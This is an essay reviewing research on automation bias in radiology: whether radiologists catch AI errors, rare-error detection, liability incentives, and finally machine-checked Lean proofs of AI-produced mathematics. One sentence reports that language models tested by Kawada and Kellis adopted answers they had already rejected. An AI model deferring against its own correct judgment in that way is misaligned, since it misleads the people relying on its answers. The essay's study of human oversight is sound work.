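When the AI detects a clot, the scan moves to the top of the radiologist's queue with an orange alert. The alert includes the image that triggered it, with a heat map over the suspicious spot. When the AI detects nothing, the scan keeps its place in the queue and gets a grey marker. A radiologist can confirm that there is no clot only by searching the whole scan.

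### How often radiologists agree with the AI

On average, radiologists agreed with 84% of the AI's alerts and 97% of its negative results. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept negative results more readily. The figures don't show this, because only about one scan in ten contains a clot, and almost any two competent readers will agree about most of the scans without one.

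If 100 of 1,000 scans show a clot, an AI that finds 87% of the clots and wrongly flags 1% of the other scans will flag 96 scans. A radiologist who reads the same scans without seeing the AI's results might find 90% of the clots and wrongly report one in 2% of the other scans. If the two make unrelated errors, the radiologist will agree with about 82% of the AI's alerts and 97% of its negative results. These rates are almost the same as the hospital's, even though this radiologist never saw the AI's results.

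The AI in this example is about as accurate as a commercial one tested on 30,678 scans at Emory University's hospitals. *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism* (Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commercial AI found 86.8% of the clots and that 92.3% of its alerts matched the radiologist's report. But radiologists wrote those reports while the AI was in use, so the 92.3% measures how often they agreed with its alerts. The study also left out almost 10,000 scans that were of poor quality or had an ambiguous report, and radiologists probably disagree with the AI more often on those.

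That AI found 99.3% of the large clots that straddle the fork of the main lung artery, but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches. Radiologists also find small clots hardest to see, so a negative result from the AI is least informative about the clots they are most likely to miss.

### Learning or deference

In the first year, radiologists at the hospital system rejected nearly 30% of the AI's alerts. By the second year they rejected 12% to 13%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Throughout, they reported clots in 2% to 3% of the scans the AI marked negative.

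Radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right. They may also have grown used to deferring to it, which would be automation bias. Suppose that 90 of every 100 alerts are correct. The same fall in rejections could then come about in two very different ways:

| | Correct alerts rejected, out of 90 | False alerts rejected, out of 10 | All alerts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 21 | 9 | 30% |
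| Second year, after learning | 3 | 9 | 12% |
| Second year, with more deference | 10 | 2 | 12% |

Radiologists who learn still catch nine of the ten false alerts, while those who defer catch only two. To find out whether its radiologists learned or deferred, a hospital could have experts re-read a random sample of each year's flagged scans without seeing the AI's result or the original report. It could also hide the alert on some scans until the radiologist had recorded an opinion, which would show how often the alert changes a radiologist's mind. The expert readings would show whether those changes were for the better. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues had neither kind of data and leave the question open.

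Some of the fall may reflect changes in which radiologists and sites were in the data, rather than individual radiologists changing their behaviour. Radiologists stayed in the data for an average of only 1.7 years after the AI arrived, so some of the sceptics may have left. More sites also joined after the first year.

The alerts may also have changed. The AI flagged about 10.7% of scans overall. If that share had stayed constant, accepting 88% of alerts instead of 70% would have added almost two clot diagnoses per 100 scans, on top of roughly nine. The researchers saw no clear change in the monthly diagnosis rate, but it varied between 7% and 14%, so a rise of that size could have gone unnoticed. Or the AI may have started raising fewer false alarms.

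Radiologists also varied widely in how often they rejected alerts. In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none, while the 5% with the highest rejection rates rejected about half or more. Chance exaggerates this spread, because some radiologists saw very few alerts, and someone who sees only one and rejects it has a rejection rate of 100%. The quarter of radiologists with the fewest scans read about seven each while the AI was in use, so they would have seen less than one alert on average. Women rejected 11.6% of alerts and men 18.0%, but experience made no clear difference.

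The software recorded how often radiologists moved the cursor over the AI's image. Those who did so for about 26% of alerts accepted 91% of their alerts. The quarter who did it least (8%) and the quarter who did it most (45%) both accepted 81%. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the radiologists who did it least ignored the alerts and those who did it most examined them critically. That is possible, but a radiologist can check an alert on the original scan without touching the AI's image, so cursor movement is a poor measure of checking.

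### What follow-up scans showed

A second scan can sometimes show who was right. Of 35,896 patients whose first scan went through the AI, 1,375 had another within 30 days. The researchers report the results as percentages, and working backwards gives the number of patients in each group where the radiologist and the AI had disagreed:

| Second scan | Radiologist had rejected an alert | Radiologist had found a clot the AI missed |
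|---|---|---|
| Both found no clot | 17 | 26 |
| Both found a clot | 8 | 7 |
| Only the radiologist found a clot | 1 | 15 |
| Only the AI found a clot | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 26 | 48 |

Eight of the 26 patients whose alert the radiologist had rejected later had a clot that both the radiologist and the AI found. The radiologist may have missed it the first time, or it may have formed since. The clot was gone in 26 patients in the right-hand column, but that doesn't show the radiologist had been wrong either, since treatment may have cleared it. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again in only 36% of follow-ups.

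These patients also aren't typical, because doctors had a reason to scan them again. The follow-up scans covered 74 patients, too few to establish how often radiologists were right to overrule the AI.

### Did the AI save time?

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the AI made radiologists more productive. Each radiologist read an average of 10.4 of these scans a month, up from 5.3, while the average time from order to diagnosis rose only slightly, from 3.57 hours to 3.72.

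The time to diagnosis starts when a doctor orders the scan, so it includes the waits for the scanner and in the queue. Radiologists typically took about 15 minutes to get from a draft to a signed report. If the AI had halved that, the total would have fallen by only about 0.12 hours, less than the margin of error. The mix of patients also changed, with emergency departments ordering 56% of the scans before the AI was introduced and 75% after.

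Scans per radiologist nearly doubled, but the total rose by only 16%, partly because 309 radiologists signed scans before the AI and only 187 did afterwards. The totals also cover different lengths of time, more than seven years before the AI and two to five years after it, depending on the site. Scans per month therefore rose by much more than 16%, but they had already tripled between 2013 and 2020. Ten scans a month is only one every three days, and radiologists who read more of them may have read fewer scans of other kinds.

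The alerts can't have saved much time by moving urgent scans up the queue, because the typical radiologist had already opened 99.7% of cases when the alert arrived. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues also cite a study by Schmuelling and colleagues, which found that reporting was no faster nine months after a hospital installed a similar AI.

Deaths within 30 days rose from 4.3% of patients to 5.1%, well outside the margin of error, although the study describes mortality as roughly unchanged. Deaths within a year hardly changed. The pandemic and the larger share of emergency patients are more likely causes of the rise than the AI, but the data can't rule out harm from the AI or establish a gain in productivity.

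They also don't include the time checking takes (V). Radiologists read every scan with or without the AI, so V here would be the minutes an alert adds or saves. Measuring it would require timing reads of similar scans with and without alerts, ideally with the alerts assigned at random.

### Radiologists make poor use of AI predictions

An experiment with chest X-rays did make that comparison. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to read X-rays from 324 past patients. For each X-ray, the radiologists estimated the probability of various conditions and decided whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history and an AI's probability for each condition. They treated the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists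 as the correct answer.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but seeing its predictions didn't make them more accurate on average, even though their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions also made them about 4% slower. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI lacked, reduced their errors by 4%.

The average hides gains and losses that cancel out. Radiologists did better with the AI when it was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when its prediction was uncertain. Someone who used the extra information correctly would never do worse on average for any kind of prediction, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes that could explain the pattern. They describe a radiologist's final estimate with this formula:

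log odds of disease = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log odds from the radiologist's own reading)

Someone who combined the two correctly would have b and d both equal to 1. The researchers estimate that b was 0.26 and d was 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, and the AI then provides evidence that should quadruple the odds. The right estimate is now 50%, but a radiologist using these weights arrives at about 30%.

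The harm comes from radiologists treating the AI's prediction as independent of what they had already seen. Underweighting the prediction wouldn't by itself make them worse, because they would still move in the right direction, just not far enough. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist notices a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%. The AI's prediction is 30%. The radiologist takes this as further evidence of disease, because it is well above 10%, and raises the estimate. But the AI's prediction reflects the same shadow. If X-rays with a shadow and real disease usually get a much higher prediction, 30% is a reason to lower the estimate.

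Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this mistake shifted radiologists' judgments in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings, and the AI's prediction did make them less accurate in those readings. The hospital study can't show whether its radiologists made the same mistake. They may have found the AI easier to use, because a heat map shows where to look, whereas a probability alone gives a radiologist nothing to check.

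Radiologists also seem to neglect AI advice outside experiments. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists who use an AI to detect bleeding in the brain. Of these, 51% said they trusted the AI when it agreed with them, but only 3% said they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. The AI can't correct radiologists' errors if they trust it only when it agrees with them. A third of those surveyed also said that the time they spent on false alerts outweighed the benefits.

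### Dividing the cases

If radiologists don't gain from seeing the AI's predictions, a hospital could give some cases to the AI and the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues worked out the best way to assign each case to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist with the AI, based on the AI's prediction. They assumed that a radiologist's reading costs $10 and the AI's costs nothing.

How to divide cases between the AI and radiologists depends on how much harm a missed diagnosis does. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should read about 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. The AI handles the cases where it is confident, and radiologists handle those where it is uncertain, because they are more accurate on them. Compared with having a radiologist read everything, the most accurate division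 makes fewer costly errors and saves $4.90 per case. The paper concludes that radiologists should mostly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

All of that saving comes from cases that no person looks at. Someone would still have to audit those cases, and the calculation leaves out that work. It also covers only one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. A radiologist who receives only the cases with uncertain AI results will know they are difficult and may read them differently.

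The conclusion could change if radiologists used AI better. If a radiologist combined the information perfectly, the best policy at a cost of $10,000 per missed diagnosis would send only 21% of cases to the AI alone and the rest to the radiologist with the AI. In the experiment, 48% of participants improved with the AI after seeing only fifty practice examples, and longer training might help more of them. The AI model dates from 2019, and a newer one would probably make confident predictions in more cases.

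### Who gets blamed for a miss

The radiologists in the experiment were reading old cases, so no patient could sue them. In a hospital, a radiologist who rejects a correct alert leaves a record that a patient's lawyer can use.

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed a bleed in a patient's brain. About 56% of jurors sided with the patient when nobody mentioned AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it. A third sided with the patient when the AI had also missed the bleed and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong.

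A follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, tested whether the radiologist's way of working matters. All 282 participants read about a patient with signs of a stroke. An AI correctly flagged the brain scan, but the radiologist saw no bleeding. Doctors then gave the patient a blood thinner, which led to permanent brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and saw no bleeding either time.

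After a single reading, 74.7% of participants sided with the patient, compared with 52.9% after two readings. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the rate in cases without AI. The study can't show whether participants were influenced by the number of readings or by the radiologist forming an opinion before seeing the AI's. Participants also judged a short written case alone, whereas real jurors hear evidence and deliberate together. Most malpractice claims settle out of court.

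These results suggest that liability gives radiologists a reason to look again before rejecting an alert, but little reason to do so before accepting one. Accepting is quicker and carries less legal risk, and the patient bears the harm of a false alarm. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients then go through unnecessary tests. A false alarm for a lung clot could also lead to unnecessary blood thinners, which can cause bleeding. Fear of lawsuits may be another reason radiologists at the hospital system came to reject fewer alerts.

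Agreeing with an AI may protect doctors outside American courts too. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked American and German members of the public and German physicians to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. The doctor had given a non-standard dose, in some versions on an AI's recommendation and in others against its advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, Americans rated the decision 5.16 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended the dose and 4.74 when it hadn't. The German physicians, who resemble the experts that German courts appoint, also judged the doctor more favourably for following the AI, but the German public made no clear distinction.

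A hospital could ask radiologists to record an opinion before they see the AI's result, then look again at any scan where the two disagree. At the clot study's rates, they would look again at only about 3% of scans. But they would have to read every scan in full first, so the AI couldn't save them any reading time. It is also unclear how many errors the second look would catch. In the mock case, the second look caught nothing but still made jurors more lenient.

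## Experiments with wrong AI advice and rare cancers

The hospital system's records can't show how many false alerts its radiologists caught, because nobody established which alerts were false. Researchers can measure this by giving doctors old cases with known answers, including some the AI gets wrong. The doctors' catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong answers that they correct.

Some cancers are nearly invisible, so a low catch rate doesn't show that the AI misled anyone. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when one's own examination would have shown it to be wrong. To measure it, researchers need to compare how the same doctors do on the same cases with and without the AI.

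### Cancers that the AI missed

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, made this comparison with ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial AI, which marked suspicious areas and scored them from 0 to 100. The researchers had deliberately included 28 cases that the AI got wrong, 14 in which it missed the cancer and 14 in which it raised a false alarm.

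| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity for cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Specificity for healthy women the AI flagged | 21% | 39% |

The median reader found 10 of the 14 missed cancers alone, but only five or six with the AI.

Readers did better on the AI's false alarms with its advice than without it, even though the advice was wrong. The AI's scores may explain this, because a low score can be reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when working alone. The AI marked three areas on it but scored them just 35, 35 and 10, and with those marks on the screen, only two readers saw a problem.

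With the AI, readers recalled fewer of the women whose cancers it had missed (39%, compared with 71% without it) and fewer of the healthy women it had flagged (61%, compared with 79%). Both changes could have the same cause if the AI's low scores reassured readers and made them less willing to recall women in general.

Another possible reason the AI did harm only on the cancers it missed is that a false alarm shows the reader where to look, while a missed cancer can only be found by searching the whole image. Readers in this test caught 39% of each kind of error, so false alarms aren't necessarily easier to catch. But these false alarms were unusually convincing, since readers working alone would have recalled most of the women anyway.

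The eye tracking gives some support to the idea that readers searched less. When the AI missed a cancer, their eyes came to rest 0.44 times a second, compared with 0.47 without the AI. On false alarms, each look lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, quotes the researchers as concluding that readers put less effort into searching when the AI failed to mark the right place, and reviewed its false alarms more quickly and superficially. When the AI was right, readers' eye movements didn't change.

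These differences are very small. Over 25 seconds, the lower rate means about 11 looks instead of 12, which hardly seems enough to explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found before. The rate also doesn't show whether they looked at the cancer. Some may have looked straight at it and judged it harmless because the AI hadn't marked it.

In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI detected cancer more accurately, and they spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. Searching this way can help when the AI is right, but it leaves less attention for a cancer that the AI hasn't marked.

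Taib and colleagues advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. They also warn against adding prompts, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on those with none. A manufacturer would need a more accurate AI to do both, since adjusting the threshold to mark more cancers also marks more healthy tissue.

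The study was limited to one AI and to readers with little experience using it. They all read without the AI first, so practice could have affected the second round.

### Altered ratings and heatmaps

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart. They read them first alone, then with an AI's rating, and finally with the rating and a heatmap of the areas that had most influenced the AI. The ratings resembled BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. To create mistakes, the researchers changed 30% of the AI's ratings by one category without telling the radiologists.

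In half of the readings of altered cases, the radiologist saw the AI's rating before deciding. In the other half, the radiologist decided first, then saw the rating and could change their mind.

| Response to a wrong rating | Rating alone | Rating with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's rating first and followed it | 36.1% | 17.8% |
| Decided first, then switched to the AI's wrong rating | 33.9% | 17.2% |

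Deciding before seeing the AI's rating made almost no difference. The second row is more worrying than the first, because the radiologists who decided first had already chosen the right rating and then gave it up, while those who saw the AI's rating first might have made the same mistake without it.

The heatmaps appeared to halve both kinds of error, but they might not do as well in a hospital. Radiologists always saw the heatmaps in the last round, after encountering the AI's mistakes in the second. The estimated benefit was also smaller in a statistical model that adjusted for other factors. In that model, the heatmaps multiplied the odds of following a wrong rating by 0.56, which would reduce the rate from 36% to about 24%.

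The way the researchers made the errors may also have helped radiologists catch them. They changed the AI's rating, but the heatmap presumably still showed what had led to the original one, so a radiologist could notice the mismatch. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis as the rating and may make the mistake look more convincing. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

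The least experienced radiologists followed 41.7% of the wrong ratings they saw first, and the most experienced followed 30.0%. Each group had only two people, so the gap could easily reflect individual differences. But an earlier experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found the same pattern among 27 radiologists. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* describes how those radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

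*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These drops somewhat overstate the harm from wrong advice because they compare it with right advice, and the radiologists would probably have got some of those ratings wrong with no advice at all.

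### Doctors with a chatbot

Training doctors in the weaknesses of AI doesn't prevent the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult diagnoses from ChatGPT-4o as well as ordinary references. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into ChatGPT's advice on three cases.

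Physicians whose advice contained no errors scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received wrong advice on three of the six cases. Across all six cases, the first group put the right diagnosis first 90.5% of the time and the second group 76.1%. If the wrong advice affected only the three cases that contained it, the second group put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those cases.

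That 62% probably overstates how often they recognised an error. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so some of the others never saw the wrong advice. The trial also had no group without AI, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from being misled and how much from missing out on good advice. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, did include a comparison without AI, and wrong advice left them less accurate than they had been at the start.

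Doctors can also read an image correctly and still follow the AI's wrong advice. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* asked trainee radiologists to rate breast images and recommend what to do next. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they changed their recommendation to follow the estimate. The language models that Kawada and Kellis tested similarly adopted answers they had already rejected. An employer who measures only whether checkers can recognise errors will therefore overestimate how many errors they stop.

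### People miss what they rarely find

In all these experiments the AI was often wrong, and in the mammogram studies cancer was also common. In real screening, both cancers and AI errors are much rarer, and people are worse at finding rare things, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect.

The psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search images for a target and found that they missed a larger share of targets when fewer images contained one. Kunar (2022) reports in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* that the volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

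Kunar describes two likely causes. When people seldom find a target, they stop searching sooner, and eye tracking shows they are more likely to never look at the target. They also demand more evidence before they say a target is present. The effect doesn't depend on tiredness, so it can appear even when a checker takes regular breaks.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, looked for the same effect among radiologists. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms into the ordinary work of an American hospital's screening service. Fifty showed cancer, but the researchers added the mammograms slowly enough that cancers made up only about 1% of the service's cases. The service's 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 in a laboratory session of about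 three hours.

| | In the clinic | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Cases with cancer | about 1% | 50% |
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases flagged | 20% | 27% |

Most of the cancers missed in the clinic were visible to radiologists who expected to find some. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 missed cancers, and at least one reader found each of the other eight.

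The radiologists missed 30% of cancers in the clinic instead of 12%. If this was only because they demanded more evidence before reporting a cancer, their false alarm rate should have fallen from 27% to about 10% under a standard model of such decisions. It fell only to 20%, and that fall could have been chance. The radiologists may therefore also have searched less thoroughly, though 50 healthy cases are too few to be sure.

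The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than how common cancer was. Evans and colleagues couldn't raise the share of cancers in a real clinic to 50% without the radiologists noticing, and a laboratory test with 1% cancers would have needed thousands of normal mammograms. They argue that motivation is unlikely to explain the results, since radiologists should try at least as hard when they believe the patients are real.

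### Rarer AI errors

A person who checks an AI's work is looking for its errors. As the AI improves, those errors become rarer, so the low-prevalence effect suggests that people will catch a smaller share of them. Using Wolfe's miss rates, we can estimate what would happen to someone who checks 1,000 outputs:

| Wrong outputs | Share missed | Errors that get through | Outputs checked per error caught |
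|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 35 | 2 |
| 100 | 16% | 16 | 12 |
| 10 | 30% | 3 | 143 |

The checker misses a much larger share of a good AI's errors, but far fewer errors get through in total, so better checking doesn't make a worse AI safer. Small improvements in the AI can still do harm if they make people much less careful. For example, if the AI improved from 100 errors to 20 but the share the checker caught fell from 84% to 15%, 17 errors would get through instead of 16.

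Nobody knows whether people respond to rare AI errors the way Wolfe's volunteers responded to rare targets. The closest evidence comes from experiments in which software marked possible targets for volunteers. Kunar reports that wrong marks did more harm when targets were rare than when they were common. This suggests that the low-prevalence effect and automation bias can make each other worse, but the experiments only made the targets rarer and did not test what happens when the software's mistakes are rarer.

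A direct test would vary how often the same errors occur. Researchers could give two groups of checkers the same 20 wrong outputs, mixed with 80 correct ones for the first group and 1,980 for the second. None of the mammogram experiments did this. Lijo's test with financial briefs came close by telling a reviewer that errors were rarer than they actually were, but the reviewer was an AI model.

Two other observations support the worry. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The errors that remain in a better AI may well be the hardest to verify. Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist who wrote an editorial on Taib's study, warns that radiologists used to a good AI might overlook a change in its performance after a software update. Hall reports that she recommends each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate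 set of cases, so that detecting a problem doesn't depend on radiologists noticing it.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

If the AI's marks draw attention away from the rest of the image, a reader could search the image before seeing them. Kunar tested this with students who had no training in mammography. They looked for a cancer that the researchers had pasted into one in ten mammograms. The software marked the cancer in 60% of those images, marked the wrong place in 20% and marked nothing in the other 20%.

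Students who searched first and then saw the marks missed fewer cancers overall than those who saw the marks from the start, and they raised no more false alarms. In a separate experiment, students could choose to see the marks after searching, and did so in only 34% of trials. If a hospital makes the AI optional, people may therefore rarely use it.

Pesapane's radiologists, by contrast, gained almost nothing from deciding first, perhaps because their task was different. Kunar's cancers were easy to recognise once someone looked at them, so a student who had found one had little reason to change their mind. Pesapane's radiologists had to judge how suspicious something looked, and a rating one category away from their own would often have seemed reasonable. Deciding first may lead people to look in places they would otherwise miss, without making them less likely to change a judgement to match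 the AI's.

People who see an AI's advice after making their own judgement may look again or simply defer to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their readings after seeing an AI's result. Some said the AI had shown them something they had overlooked, while others said they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI.

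People may also search less carefully if they know that help is coming. Kunar cites eye-tracking work by Du-Crow and colleagues, in which people looked at less of an image when they expected software to mark it afterwards than when they had no software. The first reading then isn't fully independent, even though the reader hasn't seen any advice.

Deciding before seeing the AI's advice also gives up any reading time the AI might have saved, so it makes sense only when the aim is to catch more cancers.

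### Making targets less rare

Another approach is to show checkers more targets. Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search 1,000 luggage X-rays, 2% of which contained a target. They added ten bursts of 40 images, half of them with targets, and told the volunteers after each of these images whether they had been right. The volunteers then missed rare targets no more often than common ones.

They also raised more false alarms, so the bursts seem to have lowered their threshold without making them better at telling targets from harmless objects. Chen and Howe (2016) note in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that in later studies of cervical screeners and airport baggage screeners, the bursts also improved this ability.

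The main drawback is the extra work, since ten bursts of 40 add 400 images to every 1,000. Chen and Howe say that the effect wears off within a few dozen images, so a checker would need to keep repeating the bursts all day. For a radiologist reading 35 mammograms in a batch, one burst would more than double the work.

Chen and Howe gave up double reading, so each image went to one person instead of two. They used the time saved to show volunteers extra images that always contained a target, with feedback after each one. This raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. The volunteers knew about the extra images, as radiologists would have to.

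Participants looked for a letter T hidden in visual noise in the first experiment and a blurry disc resembling a tumour in the second. They found more targets with the method than under double reading, but they also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that participants had become better at telling images with a target from those without one. In the first experiment, participants also took an average of 22.8 seconds to decide that an image contained no target, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. Chen and Howe recommended against trying the method in a clinic.

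Other remedies have done no better. Peltier and Becker (2017) list several in *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Neither making people respond more slowly nor showing them half of the image first helped. Falsely telling people that they had missed targets made them find more, but they again raised more false alarms. One study almost eliminated the effect by letting people correct an accidental "no", but other researchers couldn't reproduce that result.

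Peltier and Becker suggest choosing better searchers instead. They tested 141 students on a search for rare targets and found that their performance varied widely. Measures such as visual memory, attention and introversion together accounted for more than half of the variation. The students who found more rare targets searched longer before giving up on an image. Students who did well with common targets also tended to do well with rare ones, so a short test full of errors could help an employer pick good checkers, though it would overestimate how many errors they would catch at work. But the students were looking for a T among Ls, and the results may not apply to experienced radiologists, who have already been through years of selection and training.

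AI developers could also design systems to flag results that are likely to be wrong, so that people know where to look harder. *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) reports on such a system for mammograms, presented in December 2026. It had a sensitivity of 93%, and 94.6% of its negative results were correct. The second figure would be above 99% in ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, so the test set must have contained many cancers. Neither figure shows whether the warnings help radiologists catch more of the AI's mistakes. The warnings also can't help with errors the AI makes with high confidence, and people may search less carefully when the reported confidence is high.

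### Test sets and routine work

Two thirds of the mammograms in Taib's study showed cancer, and the AI was wrong on 47% of them. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane's study showed cancer, and 30% of the ratings were wrong. Researchers need test sets like these because ten readers would have to read thousands of ordinary mammograms to come across 14 cancers that an AI had missed.

The results probably overstate how many of the AI's errors people would catch in routine work. Evans and colleagues found that radiologists search harder when they keep seeing cancers, and those who keep seeing the AI fail have a reason to doubt it. But the results could also understate how many errors people would catch, because readers had little time to learn what a particular AI tends to get wrong, and their mistakes couldn't hurt a patient.

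The experiments also provide little evidence on whether using AI does more good than harm. Suppose an AI misses 10 of every 100 cancers. At the rates in Taib's study, readers alone would find about seven of those 10, and readers with the AI about four. The AI would make up for that loss if it helped readers find three or four more of the 90 cancers it marks. The Swedish MASAI trial, in which AI-supported reading found 29% more cancers, suggests that the gains can be much larger. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* cites another study, published a week after Taib's, in which AI brought general radiologists' cancer detection closer to that of breast specialists.

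Data from routine screening provide a hint about the catch rate. In the German PRAIM study, among examinations the AI classified as normal, radiologists found cancer about 45% less often when at least one of them used the AI software. This is almost the same proportional drop as the fall from 71% to 39% in Taib's study, but the match may be a coincidence because the German comparison was small and not randomised.

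A screening programme could get a better answer by combining the two methods. It could collect mammograms of cancers its AI had missed, add them slowly to the ordinary workload as Evans and colleagues did, and randomly show or hide the AI's result. Each radiologist in the American study saw only about eight test cases in nine months, which is too few to judge any one person. The group's combined results would still show how many of the AI's misses the programme's radiologists catch when they aren't expecting a test.

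## Judging AI's research: machine-checked proofs and safety proposals

A mammogram reader has to stay alert for cancers that rarely appear. Mathematicians can have a computer check a proof for errors, and it checks the millionth step exactly as it checked the first. People who judge AI safety research often have only their own and their colleagues' opinions to rely on.

AI already produces more mathematics than people could check by reading. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers, and its models had spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). A referee who spent a week on each paper would need about 14 years to check them all.

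One of those papers proves the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002. Many practical problems are too hard to solve exactly, so computer scientists look for quick methods that come close. One such problem is to split a network's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The best known quick method always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP.

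### How Lean checks a proof

OpenAI supplied this proof both as a written paper and in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics that a computer can check.

A simple example is the proof that two even numbers add up to an even number. "Even" means twice a whole number, so the two numbers can be written as 2a and 2b. Their sum is 2a + 2b, which equals 2(a + b) by the distributive law, and that is twice a whole number. In Lean, every step has to rest on a definition, an axiom or an earlier theorem. A small program called the kernel checks that the rule applies and gives exactly the claimed result. If an author uses the distributive law where it doesn't apply, the kernel rejects the proof. A proof of a famous conjecture has far more steps, but the kernel checks each one the same way.

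Mathematicians have to trust the kernel but not the author, so it makes no difference whether a person or an AI wrote the proof, or how they found it. The kernel can have bugs, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematician's blog about Lean, mentions one found this year. Checking the proof with a second, independently written kernel gives some protection, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* includes this among the checks that anyone can repeat on an earlier set of OpenAI results. Lean also lets authors leave a gap in a proof by writing "sorry", or add axioms of their own, but software can search for both.

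Checking a proof by machine takes computer time instead of human attention. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and that the Lean version runs to 17.4 million lines. A person reading a line every ten seconds would need about 24 working years to finish it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He could run the check only after the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

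### Checking what the theorem says

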